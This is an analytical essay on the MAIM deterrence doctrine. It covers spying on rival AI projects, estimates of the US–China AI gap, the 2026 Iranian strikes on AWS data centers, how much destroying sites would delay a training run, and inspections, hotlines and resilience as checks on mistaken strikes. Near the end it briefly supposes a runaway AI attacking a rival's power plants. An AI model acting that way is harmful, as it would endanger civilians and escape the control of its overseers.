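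An analyst has to estimate a building's power supply, infer what chips it holds, and then judge what the chips are used for and how close the project is to superintelligence. The judgment about use is the most likely to go wrong. Better pictures can narrow the estimates of power and chips, but the same hardware can train a dangerous model, rank videos for an app or answer customers' questions, and the building looks much the same from above. American analysts made a similar mistake in Iraq, where they correctly judged that aluminum tubes could be used in centrifuges but wrongly concluded that Iraq intended to use them that way. Judging how close a project is to superintelligence may be even harder, but an analyst who is wrong about what the chips are used for can produce a false positive before reaching that step.

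### Arnold's objection to MAIM

Jason Ross Arnold, an American political scientist, thinks problems like these undermine Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he argues that governments may focus too much on chips, computing power and data centers, which are the easiest to track, when better algorithms, new model designs and ways of learning from less data could matter as much. He imagines American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a nationwide cloud service. The same officials might miss a powerful new model design because it requires no new construction.

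Progress may also come in bursts, too fast for spies to report in time. A government that suspects a breakthrough must then wait for better evidence or attack without it. Arnold adds that each side may fear that the other suspects it of a breakthrough and will attack, and so may want to strike first. The motive then becomes preemptive as well as preventive, because each side thinks the other is about to attack.

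AI development is also spread over many places. Arnold counts at least a dozen American labs building frontier models, plus several in Europe, some with more than one site. He thinks China can judge American progress more easily than the United States can judge China's, since security at American labs is lax and Chinese labs are probably much harder to infiltrate. But Chinese companies reveal a lot by publishing their model weights.

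Finally, he worries that spying can itself provoke a rival. A spy who learns how close a lab is to superintelligence may also learn how to copy its work, so the victim has trouble telling monitoring from theft. The victim may respond with more secrecy or with false information that understates its progress, and either would make the other side's next estimate less accurate.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply to Arnold, as they did to Rehman and his colleagues, that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence, not from MAIM. They think MAIM would reduce that danger through gradual escalation, talks and eventually inspections.

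Hendrycks and Khoja fairly point out that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and would continue to do so without MAIM. On speed, they rely on their estimate that automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence. Oscar Delaney lists a similar argument in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, that China would probably have time to notice at that pace. Much faster progress might catch China unawares, while much slower progress might never give the United States a decisive lead. But the extra time helps only if the rival notices when automated research begins, and a company could begin without building anything, by switching its existing data centers from serving customers to research.

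The reply is weakest in addressing the concern that states may watch the wrong things. Inspections would help, but they require an agreement that doesn't exist yet. Until it does, governments would rely on the indicators Arnold distrusts.

Poor visibility also weakens deterrence. A threat gives a country a reason to hold back only if holding back makes an attack less likely. Suppose a country that races has a 60 percent chance of being sabotaged, while one that holds back has a 10 percent chance, because its rival sometimes makes mistakes. Restraint lowers the risk by 50 percentage points. If worse intelligence changed those chances to 45 and 35 percent, restraint would lower the risk by only 10 points, and the country would have little reason not to race. So Arnold's objection applies to MAIM specifically, though Hendrycks and Khoja are right that dropping MAIM would not improve any country's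 intelligence about its rivals.

### Estimates of the American lead

Public estimates of how far China is behind the United States vary widely, largely because they measure different things.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared the overall test scores of publicly available models. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed American model, had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on November 4, and it grew by a day each day after that because no better open-weight model came out.

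The gap between open-weight and closed models looks larger in hacking than in general ability. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the closed models. Early that year, open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months on Epoch's general index. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, measured a cyber gap of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

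Strictly speaking, these figures compare open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, with closed ones. Labs in either country may have better models they haven't released. The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models eight to ten months behind on tests with private questions but only four to six months behind on public ones. This may be because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not.

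Released models can also be weaker than the models the lab keeps. Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights, according to Maier (*Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). A foreign agency that tested the released version would underestimate what Moonshot can do.

Epoch AI estimates that the Horinger data center has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world. The share could range from about 3 to 12 percent, allowing only for the uncertainty about Horinger. The gap in chip production is wider. Epoch puts Nvidia's 2026 lead over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory, which advanced AI chips need, at 73 to 1.

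| Measurement | Size of the gap | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, overall scores | 93 days | Unreleased models on both sides |
| Epoch AI, cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months | Every other skill, and unreleased models |
| Epoch AI, Horinger and Colossus 2 | 7 percent of the capacity | All other sites, rented computing abroad, and the quality of the models |
| Epoch AI, memory for AI chips | 73 to 1 | Chips that China imports or rents |

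All of these figures can be right at once. A country with much less computing power can stay three months behind if following takes less of it than leading, for example because the country can copy. In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the American cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of extracting abilities from American models on an industrial scale, a practice known as distillation. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that China called the accusations unfounded. If the agencies are right, the three-month gap shows how fast Chinese labs can follow, but is weaker evidence that they could take the lead.

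The choice of measure could matter a great deal to a government deciding whether to attack. An official might conclude from the 93 days alone that China was about to catch up, or from the 7 percent alone that it never could.

### Advances that stay hidden

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones and needed much less computing power. Technology shares fell sharply. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise, according to The Cipher Brief, as quoted by AI Frontiers.

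DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind the best public model when it came out, by Raschka's measure. Getting that close took surprisingly little computing. DeepSeek had also hidden little, having released a preview of R1 in November 2024 and the underlying model in December. Anyone who judged Chinese progress mainly by counting chips could easily have missed the importance of both releases.

A more recent American advance was much better hidden. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They made the discoveries "in recent months" and told the American government. They are still withholding their methods and the exact dates. Satellites could not have detected this work. The public had a hint three days before the announcement,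 when the NSA urged a faster move to newer forms of cryptography.

The two companies disclosed the discovery because they wanted people to replace the weak cryptography. A government that planned to read a rival's messages would have kept it secret. Publicly known advances are therefore a biased sample, which probably leaves out many that a rival would most want to know about.

It is also unclear whether Chinese labs have found the same weaknesses. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) describes a report by researchers in Finland and China, who credited Chinese models with helping to find 63 flaws, 25 of them critical, in technologies meant to protect data against future computers. Those findings show ability in a related field, but Anthropic and OpenAI say their own findings don't affect the American standards for that kind of protection,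 so the two sets of findings are hard to compare.

Leaks can also reveal hidden facts. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, from the newsletter Tech Buzz China, examines a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, talks in detail about his company's computing resources and Huawei's hardware. Tech Buzz China still had to compare his claims with technical papers and supply-chain data to judge whether they were plausible. An intelligence agency would also have to ask whether someone had leaked such a transcript on purpose.

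China has the same difficulty with American labs. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. The public already knew about both models. Anthropic and OpenAI have not named the models behind the December findings.

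### A new site and a sudden silence

Suppose a government's satellites find a large new data center in a rival country, with heavy cooling and its own power plant. At about the same time, the company that owns it stops publishing research.

A sudden stop in publication can reveal a secret project. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He correctly guessed that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin. Their silence was unusual because physicists had published such results freely in peacetime. Silence is weaker evidence of a secret project in AI, because companies compete for customers and several of the leading American ones stopped publishing the details of their best models years ago.

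| Possible explanation | What else the government would expect to see |
|---|---|
| The company is serving more customers and guarding trade secrets | Heavy data traffic to the outside, new products, more sales staff |
| The site runs recommendations for shopping or video apps | Constant power use and fast links to those apps |
| The company fears theft, sabotage or sanctions on its chips | Tighter security, while products keep coming out |
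| The research is going badly | Departures and disappointing models |
| The military is using the site for a narrower purpose, such as analyzing images | Military contractors and data links to military bases |
| The state is secretly trying to build superintelligence | Researchers arriving from several companies, little outside traffic, silence at other labs too |

The military explanation is not innocent, but it would not justify a strike meant to stop superintelligence.

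Together, the new site and the silence are weaker evidence than they may seem. Suppose the government starts from a 2 percent chance that such a company is secretly trying to build superintelligence. Suppose also that every secret project would need a large site and 80 percent would stop publishing, while half of ordinary leading companies would need such a site and 40 percent would stop publishing. Each sign then doubles the odds, and the two together raise the probability from 2 to about 8 percent. That is far below the 40 percent that the calm government in the earlier example needs, but twice the alarmed government's threshold of 4 percent. Even 8 percent is too high if ordinary companies that build large sites are also more likely to stop publishing, for instance because both are part of preparing a new product.

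Steady power use would be limited evidence that a data center is training an AI. Chatbot use tends to fall at night, while a training run draws power steadily, but ChinaTalk notes that recommendation systems also run around the clock with little overnight drop. Automated AI research might also be hard to recognize from its power use, because it would involve running many AIs at once, much as serving customers does.

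Data traffic is more informative, since a site that serves millions of people has to send them data. The company's public models also help. If they keep improving, the company has probably just become more secretive about how it makes them. If they stall while its computing power grows, either the research is failing or the company is using the new chips for something it isn't releasing.

Researchers may provide the best evidence, as they did when Peierls checked the lecture lists of German universities. The government could check whether researchers still attend conferences, change jobs and advertise for students. Suppose it learned that leading scientists from three competing companies had all moved to the new site, and that this would happen in 60 percent of secret projects but only 3 percent of ordinary ones. The probability of a secret project would rise from 8 to about 62 percent. The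 government still would not know how close the project was to success, and a rival that knew what analysts were looking for could keep sending some of its scientists to conferences to hide the project.

A government would probably have time to examine a rival's new data center before it started running. At Horinger, workers began clearing land in October 2023 and the first building was running by June 2025, which gave observers about twenty months' notice. A government would get no such notice if a company moved its secret work into a data center that was already running.

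## Whether destroying data centers would stop an AI project

### The strikes in the Gulf

On March 1, 2026, a day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Another strike landed near a third Amazon data center, in Bahrain, and damaged it. According to Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers* (2026), no country had deliberately attacked commercial data centers in wartime before.

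The Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers in the Gulf damaged the buildings and cut their power, and the fire-suppression systems then caused water damage. About 60 AWS services failed or ran badly, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. Banks, payment companies and delivery apps across the region had outages.

AWS splits each region into availability zones, separate data centers that back each other up. The drones disabled two of the UAE's three zones at once, so the usual recovery plans failed, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. Bahrain lost a second zone in April, and the whole region went offline. Iran attacked an Amazon site there again on July 21.

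Many customers recovered much faster than the buildings. EnterpriseAM, a business news site, soon moved to an AWS location elsewhere and restored its missing data from its own copies. The ride-hailing company Careem and the delivery company Talabat also came back online. But at the end of April, AWS still expected full restoration in the UAE to take several months, according to Developing Telecoms' *AWS says restoring UAE and Bahrain cloud regions will ‘take several months’*. According to Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, AWS announced on September 15 that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones. AWS promised to give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

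The Fars news agency said that Iran had attacked the Bahrain site to find out how such centers supported enemy military and intelligence work, according to Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*. American forces run some AI on AWS, but they normally have to keep government data in the United States or on military bases. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether these sites did any military work. It suggests that Iran also wanted to scare off investors and disrupt daily life.

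None of these motives involves stopping AI research, and Iran did not accuse Amazon of training a dangerous model in the Gulf. Iran was retaliating in a war that had already begun, and it also hit airports, hotels and oil facilities.

A strike on Tehran five weeks later, on April 6, came closer to being an attack on an AI project. It destroyed the computing center of Sharif University of Technology, which had spent two years training AI models in Persian. The university's president, Masoud Tajrishi, said the attackers "did not want us to achieve AI technology", according to Al Jazeera's *Top university says US-Israel attack targeted Iran’s progress, AI learning*. The United States and Israel gave no official reason. Israel had said it would attack alleged military infrastructure inside Iranian universities, according to The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples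 healthcare system* (2026). By then the war had affected more than 30 universities, and the targets included a photonics laboratory and a satellite laboratory. A broad campaign against Iranian research explains the strike at least as well as fear of Iranian AI does, and there is no sign that Sharif was anywhere near superintelligence.

### What an attack destroys and what survives

| Part of the project | Whether the owner can protect it with copies | What an attack could cost |
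|---|---|---|
| Chips | No, though the owner can spread them over several sites | New chips, when many other buyers also want them |
| Power and cooling equipment | No, though spares help | Months, or years if the site needs a new grid connection |
| Model weights and saved training runs | Yes, cheaply | The work done since the last copy |
| Code and training data | Yes | Little, if copies exist elsewhere |
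| Trained staff | No, but they can move | Little if they survive, perhaps years if they don't |

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes large training clusters as costly and slow to rebuild, and notes that getting a grid connection alone can take years in parts of the United States. A large budget doesn't guarantee a quick recovery. According to Haranas's *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026), Amazon planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure, but had no date for reopening in Bahrain. The delay may be due more to the war than to the difficulty of construction, since few companies would hurry to rebuild where missiles are still landing.

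A training run can survive the loss of its building because developers regularly save its state. They have to, since hardware fails often. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B, yet kept the run productive more than 90 percent of the time. The saved state is several times larger than the finished weights but fits on a few drives.

Copies help only if someone has made them and kept them far enough away. After the Sharif strike, Sharif University of Technology (2026) said it had lost research data accumulated over decades. *Iranians condemn strike on a top university* (The Boston Globe, 2026) reports one Iranian response that the country's knowledge is "not embedded in concrete", though some of it was on servers. Every extra copy of an AI company's weights also gives thieves another chance to steal them, so a company that worries mainly about spies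 may keep too few copies to protect the weights from bombing.

The quick recovery of Careem and EnterpriseAM is only partly reassuring for an AI developer. AWS can find the few servers a news site needs almost anywhere, but few places have the tens of thousands of idle advanced chips needed for a frontier training run.

### Losing one site in ten

Suppose a company spreads a 100-day training run equally over ten sites, and an attack destroys one of them on day 60. Assume the company has an up-to-date copy of the run elsewhere, the other nine sites carry on at their normal speed, and it has no spare chips and can't replace the lost site in time. The remaining work would have taken ten sites 40 days. Nine sites need about 44.4 days, so the attack delays the model by about 4.4 days.

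More generally, if R days of work remain and an attack destroys k of n equal sites, the delay is

R × k/(n − k).

The delay grows slowly at first and then very fast.

| What the attacker destroys | Delay |
|---|---|
| One site on day 60 | 4 days |
| Five sites on day 60 | 40 days |
| Seven sites on day 60 | 93 days |
| Nine sites on day 60 | 360 days |
| One site every ten days from day 60, until the run ends | 23 days |
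| One site on day 60, which held the only copy of the run | 71 days |

In the row with an attack every ten days, the attacker also destroys seven sites but gains only about a quarter of the delay, because the later sites keep working until they are hit. This is a problem for MAIM's escalation ladder, because starting small gives the rival time to finish its project as well as time to back down.

The assumptions could be wrong in either direction. A company that also serves customers could avoid a delay by moving chips from that work to training, though it would lose revenue. But chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly, which gives companies a reason to concentrate them. If the whole run were at one site and the company had to build another, the delay could be more than a year, judging by the twenty months Huawei needed at Horinger.

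### Whether sabotage would hold back a determined power

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, argue that a state could rebuild its data centers, move the training elsewhere, or spread it out so that no single site mattered much. A military project might put its computers underground. They also doubt that China would dare to attack, because its leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, also consider the threat not credible, partly because an attacker would have to hit hundreds of targets. Mazarr adds that a state that reached superintelligence before the attack could prevent it.

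An attacker would need to hit hundreds of targets to stop a country's whole AI industry, but only seven to delay the ten-site project by three months. Destroying seven large data centers at once would still be an act of war, and the owner could raise the number needed by spreading the work across more sites.

The UAE is considering putting data centers underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. But Brookings warns that such measures are expensive and may not protect against sustained drone attacks or the loss of outside power. An underground data center would still need a supply of electricity and a way to release heat.

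Retaliation is probably the best of these objections. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* that the United States responded to Iran's attacks by hitting an Iranian data center. The two countries were already at war, so this is weak evidence of what would happen in peacetime. But it is easy to see why a government would respond that way, and doing so would undo much of the attacker's gain. If China delayed an American project by three months and the United States then delayed China's by three months, the American lead would be unchanged.

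Defenders of MAIM answer that an attack doesn't have to stop a project permanently. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article argues that the gap in ability between the two countries is what matters. If AI research speeds up enough, a small gap in time could become a large gap in ability, so even a short disruption might matter a lot.

The numbers give this limited support. If the rival's real lead were the 93 days that Raschka measured between closed and open-weight models, an attacker in the ten-site example would have to destroy seven sites at once to cancel it. Destroying one would hardly reduce it. If the leader had automated its research and were progressing twelve times as fast as before, it would lose about seven weeks of progress at the old pace in a four-day delay. But the attacker would gain only four days, and the leader would then continue to pull away at nearly the same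 speed.

A short delay could still be enough if the attacker was about to finish its own system, steal the leader's weights or conclude an agreement. The same comment describes theft as a kind of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the attacker and the leader. Theft wouldn't help a government that feared losing control of superintelligence, because there would then be two copies to worry about.

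The other reply is that the threat of intervention alone could deter a dangerous project, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* suggests. That is possible, but a rival that expects an attack to set it back four days has little reason to stop. To be deterred, it would have to expect a large, simultaneous attack, and it would find that threat the hardest to believe because such an attack would lead to retaliation.

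The Gulf is a rough test of how developers react to danger. Goldman reports that insurance for data centers has become much more expensive and that some companies are reconsidering their plans. But the Gulf states remain committed to AI, and AWS says it will stay in Bahrain for the long term. The threat of attack seems to affect companies mostly by raising their costs. A government that believed its survival depended on superintelligence could pay those costs itself.

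### What AI could change about cyberattacks

A cyberattack might avoid some of the problems of bombing, since it kills fewer people and the attacker can deny it. But Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, writes that although people have long described cyberweapons as strategic, governments have nearly always used them for tactical purposes. Broad, lasting effects have been rare. Sulmeyer, formerly the Pentagon's senior official for cyber policy, says this is because attackers have struggled to predict what their operations would do, work within complicated secrecy rules, and assemble enough experts for sophisticated, large-scale attacks.

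He expects AI to change this, mainly by easing the shortage of experts. AI agents that can pursue a goal with some independence could do work that used to need a large skilled team. Stuxnet took years of such work to sabotage one plant. If AI made similar operations require little skilled labor, a government might be able to disrupt many data centers at once, which would weaken the objection that there are too many targets.

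It is less clear that AI would make the results predictable. A government that wants to stop a rival's superintelligence needs to know whether its attack worked, how long the effect will last and whether the rival has a clean copy elsewhere. More expert labor helps only if the attacker can get that information. Without it, the attacker may overestimate q in the strike threshold, as the teams with a secret cyberweapon did in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*.

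The state most likely to want to sabotage a superintelligence project is usually behind in AI, and its target would be the organization with the best AI in the world, which could use that AI to defend itself. The leading projects may still be easy to penetrate for now, but that could change as they get closer to superintelligence, which is when a rival would be most eager to attack. A government that expected this would have a reason to strike early, even though its evidence would be weaker.

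### Whether an attack could speed up the target

After Israel bombed Osirak, Iraq gave its nuclear scientists far more money and moved their work into hiding. An attack on a company's data centers might similarly lead its government to take over the company's AI project, fund it and close it to outsiders. This is an inference from nuclear programs, since nobody has yet seen how a leading AI project responds to such an attack.

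An attack could speed up a project considerably, because the government could respond by pooling resources that companies now keep apart. Suppose the company in the ten-site example has two competitors of the same size in the same country. After it loses one site, the government uses all three companies' computers for the first company's training run. With 29 sites instead of nine, the remaining 400 site-days would take about 14 days, and the run would finish 26 days earlier than if nobody had attacked.

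In practice, merging the companies would take months, and some researchers might quit. Tripling the computing power wouldn't triple the speed of research. But a project that was two years from superintelligence would have more time to benefit from the merger. If an attack delayed it by three months, the government would only have to speed up research by an eighth to make up for the delay.

A project that is already going as fast as it can has less room to accelerate after an attack. Iraq's scientists had little money or organization before the 1981 strike, whereas the leading AI companies already spend enormous sums and have their governments' attention. More money would not immediately produce more advanced chips. China could probably gain less than the United States from a crash program, because it makes far fewer of these chips. Attacks have not always accelerated nuclear programs either.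 Syria apparently gave up after losing its reactor, and Iran has not visibly rebuilt.

There is stronger reason to expect an attack to make a project more secret than to expect it to make the project faster. A commercial lab has to release products, recruit openly and satisfy investors, all of which give outsiders some idea of its progress. If the state took over the project, it could stop all three immediately. If the attacker was wrong and the company was only running chatbots, the government might respond by starting the secret superintelligence project that the attack was meant to prevent, using the same staff and a saved copy of the weights.

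## Ways to keep a mistaken suspicion from ending in a strike

A mistaken strike can be worse than doing nothing, so researchers have proposed safeguards for each stage leading up to one. Some would make a government less afraid of a rival's project or help it check its suspicion. Others would slow its decision to strike or make it safer to leave the project alone.

### Before a suspicion forms

A government has less reason to attack a rival's project if it trusts the rival not to abuse the AI it builds. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could earn that trust from its adversaries. They use "restraint" to mean a decision not to threaten another country's survival, even with AI that would make this easy.

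A simple promise does not solve the commitment problem. A penalty that looks large today might be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger, and other countries might no longer be able to impose it. The people in charge may also change, or find domination more tempting once they can achieve it. Patell and Guest therefore look at signals that require the sender to give something up.

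| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge | Voters may not mind breaking a promise to a rival |
| Sunk | At once, whatever it does later | Paying for research on making AI follow published rules | An aggressive state would pay too |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | Continuing to fund that research | An aggressive state would pay too |
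| Reducible | At once, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | AI chips held abroad as a deposit | The deposit may be too small, or the state may take it back by force |

Spending money up front does little to show that a government is peaceful, because an aggressive government would gain even more than a peaceful one by avoiding an attack while it is still building. In the basic version of Patell and Guest's model, a pledge prevents war only if a government that broke it would lose at least as much as an aggressive government would gain from domination. A deposit could in principle be that large. For example, the United States might keep many of its chips in a country it doesn't control, use them remotely, and lose them if it broke its pledge. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to agree to anything like this today.

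They also consider guarantees that would remove the option to dominate, such as AI that refuses to help or weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks. But developers can't yet make AI refuse reliably, and an AI without dangerous abilities might still help invent a weapon or build a successor that has those abilities.

An adversary is easier to reassure if it doubts that AI can give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would abuse it. The alarmed government from the earlier example attacks if it sees more than a 4 percent chance of disaster. If it is sure that the United States will gain such an advantage, American signals have to convince it that the chance of abuse is below 4 percent. If it sees only an even chance that the advantage is possible, and an even chance that the United States would get it first, it will hold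 back as long as it puts the chance of abuse below 16 percent. The American promise also needn't last forever if the adversary expects to catch up.

This is a reason for optimism, but it may not last. The adversary's doubts would shrink as American AI improved, so signals that were good enough in 2026 might fail when they mattered most. Some signals could also backfire. Patell and Guest note that new rules for AI-derived weapons might suggest that the United States was about to have such weapons.

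There is some evidence that assurances can work. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment by Takei (2025), which concluded that concern for reputation can make assurances credible. But a bad reputation can make a government's assurances less credible, and the United States has twice bombed Iran while negotiating with it.

Barnett and Scher suggest that countries give their rivals less reason for suspicion. Countries could agree not to put data centers in bunkers or on submarines. They could also start tracking AI chips before anyone has built a secret site, because the longer they wait, the more chips will be in unrecorded places.

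### Checking a suspicion

An accused state has to show what its known data centers are doing, and also that it has no others, which is much harder.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a possible agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance. Data centers would keep tamper-evident records of how they used their chips. A joint secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and could request access to a site if the two didn't match. Special chips might also use cryptography to prove what they had been used for without revealing the training method. An innocent company could then answer an accusation with records that would have been very hard to fake afterward.

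A government would have to keep those records before anyone accused it. Iraq could not clear itself because it had destroyed much of the evidence along with its weapons. South Africa announced in 1993 that it had built and dismantled six nuclear bombs, then gave inspectors its production records and broad access to its sites. The inspectors found no sign that it had kept any material back. But South Africa had given up its weapons voluntarily and wanted the world to know. A government that feared an attack might, like Iran, prefer to keep inspectors out.

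To consider how many inspections would be enough, Daley looks back to early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, not scientific findings. Partly because the two sides could not agree on a number, the talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests.

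An AI example shows why experts couldn't have settled the number. Suppose a warning leaves a government 27 percent sure that a rival is running a secret superintelligence project at one of its 20 large data centers. Inspectors who would certainly recognize the project visit some of the centers at random and find nothing.

| Sites inspected | Chance the project exists, if all sites are known | The same, if there was an even chance that any such project was at an unknown site |
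|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 27% |
| 3 | 24% | 25% |
| 7 | 19% | 23% |
| 18 | 3.5% | 17% |
| 20 | 0% | 16% |

The calm government would attack only if the figure reached 40 percent, so it would not have attacked even without inspections. The alarmed government would want 18 inspections, because it needs the figure to fall below 4 percent. The number of inspections needed therefore depends on how much a government fears the project. If the project might be at an unknown site, even 20 clean inspections wouldn't satisfy the alarmed government, and the accused state would have to account for its chips as well as its buildings.

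Inspections can also harm a country that is wrongly suspected. Daley draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's argument that access which reassures a rival can also reveal weaknesses for it to exploit later. He thinks AI makes this worse, because better analysis lets inspectors detect more cheating but also infer more secrets from the same records. He adds that a country which expects its lead to bring a lasting monopoly has little reason to accept monitoring. It might still accept some to avoid being bombed, but by then it could be too late to start keeping records.

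### Crisis channels

The quickest way to check a suspicion is to ask. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, so in 1963 the two governments set up a direct teletype link, known as the hotline. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* during the Arab–Israeli war, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were on their way only to investigate. Soviet ships were shadowing the American fleet, so Moscow had some way to check this.

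Later agreements required the superpowers to tell each other about certain nuclear accidents and unexplained warning signals (1971), and to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches (1988). Notice helps only if it reaches the right people, which didn't happen with the Norwegian rocket in 1995. Calls between governments also help only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

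In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits. The White House calls these talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", though "super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI in general (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

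Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the U.S. and Chinese governments should each be able to warn the other quickly of a serious incident involving their own models. But as of November 17, neither had said publicly who would staff the channel for these warnings, which incidents it would cover or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned that without shared criteria, one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen two days later, Xi urged cooperation on safety while Trump opposed global AI rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). By early December, neither government seemed to have announced that the channel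 was working.

Even a working channel would help more with some mistakes than with others. If a runaway American AI attacked Chinese power plants, a quick warning from Washington might keep Beijing from blaming the US government. A call would do less for a government wrongly accused of running a secret project, because a guilty government would deny it too. To clear itself, the accused government would also have to offer evidence its rival could check.

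### The decision to attack

A government that is still unsure about its suspicion can limit how it responds. Barnett and Scher recommend escalation ladders with no large jumps in severity and clear ways to de-escalate. An attacker that starts small does less damage if it is wrong, and may learn of its mistake before it does anything worse. But a government short of time may skip the early steps, as with MAIM's ladder.

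Patell and Guest suggest that the United States require the president to consult Congress before using force against another state. They propose this mainly to reassure rivals, but it would also give Congress a chance to question the evidence for a strike. Presidents now often order limited strikes first and report to Congress within 48 hours. The Trump administration held that it didn't need congressional approval to bomb Iran in 2025.

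The wording of such a law would determine which attacks it covered. A 2014 bill covered combat operations by members of the armed forces that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. One night of bombing data centers would fall outside it, and so might a cyberattack. Consultation also fails if everyone relies on the same bad evidence, as Congress and the White House did over Iraq.

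After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the agreement between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. Human involvement would help if people had time to ask where a report came from, as American officials apparently did in the case of the Chinese ship. It wouldn't have helped with Iraq, where people made the mistakes themselves.

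### Leaving the project alone

Mazarr proposes Resilient Equilibrium as an alternative to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would watch the other's progress closely and keep up with it. Most importantly, each would prepare its society to withstand harm from AI, for example by protecting its power grid and networks and planning how to operate when they fail.

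He thinks MAIM gets the logic of nuclear deterrence backward, because the Cold War stayed peaceful through each side's ability to retaliate, not through a standing threat to strike first. Similarly, a country that could absorb an AI-enabled attack and hit back would have less need to stop its rival's project.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), a RAND paper, makes a similar case. It proposes that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons as they appear. The strategy aims neither to win the race to AGI nor to slow it. The best precedent is the Soviet decision not to launch on warning, which relied on enough missiles surviving an attack.

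These strategies raise the strike threshold mainly by lowering L, the loss if a rival succeeds. If resilience lowered the alarmed government's estimate of its loss from 1,000 to 100, its threshold would rise from 4 to 40 percent. It would then wait after a single warning that left it 27 percent sure, even without an inspector or hotline to prevent a mistaken strike.

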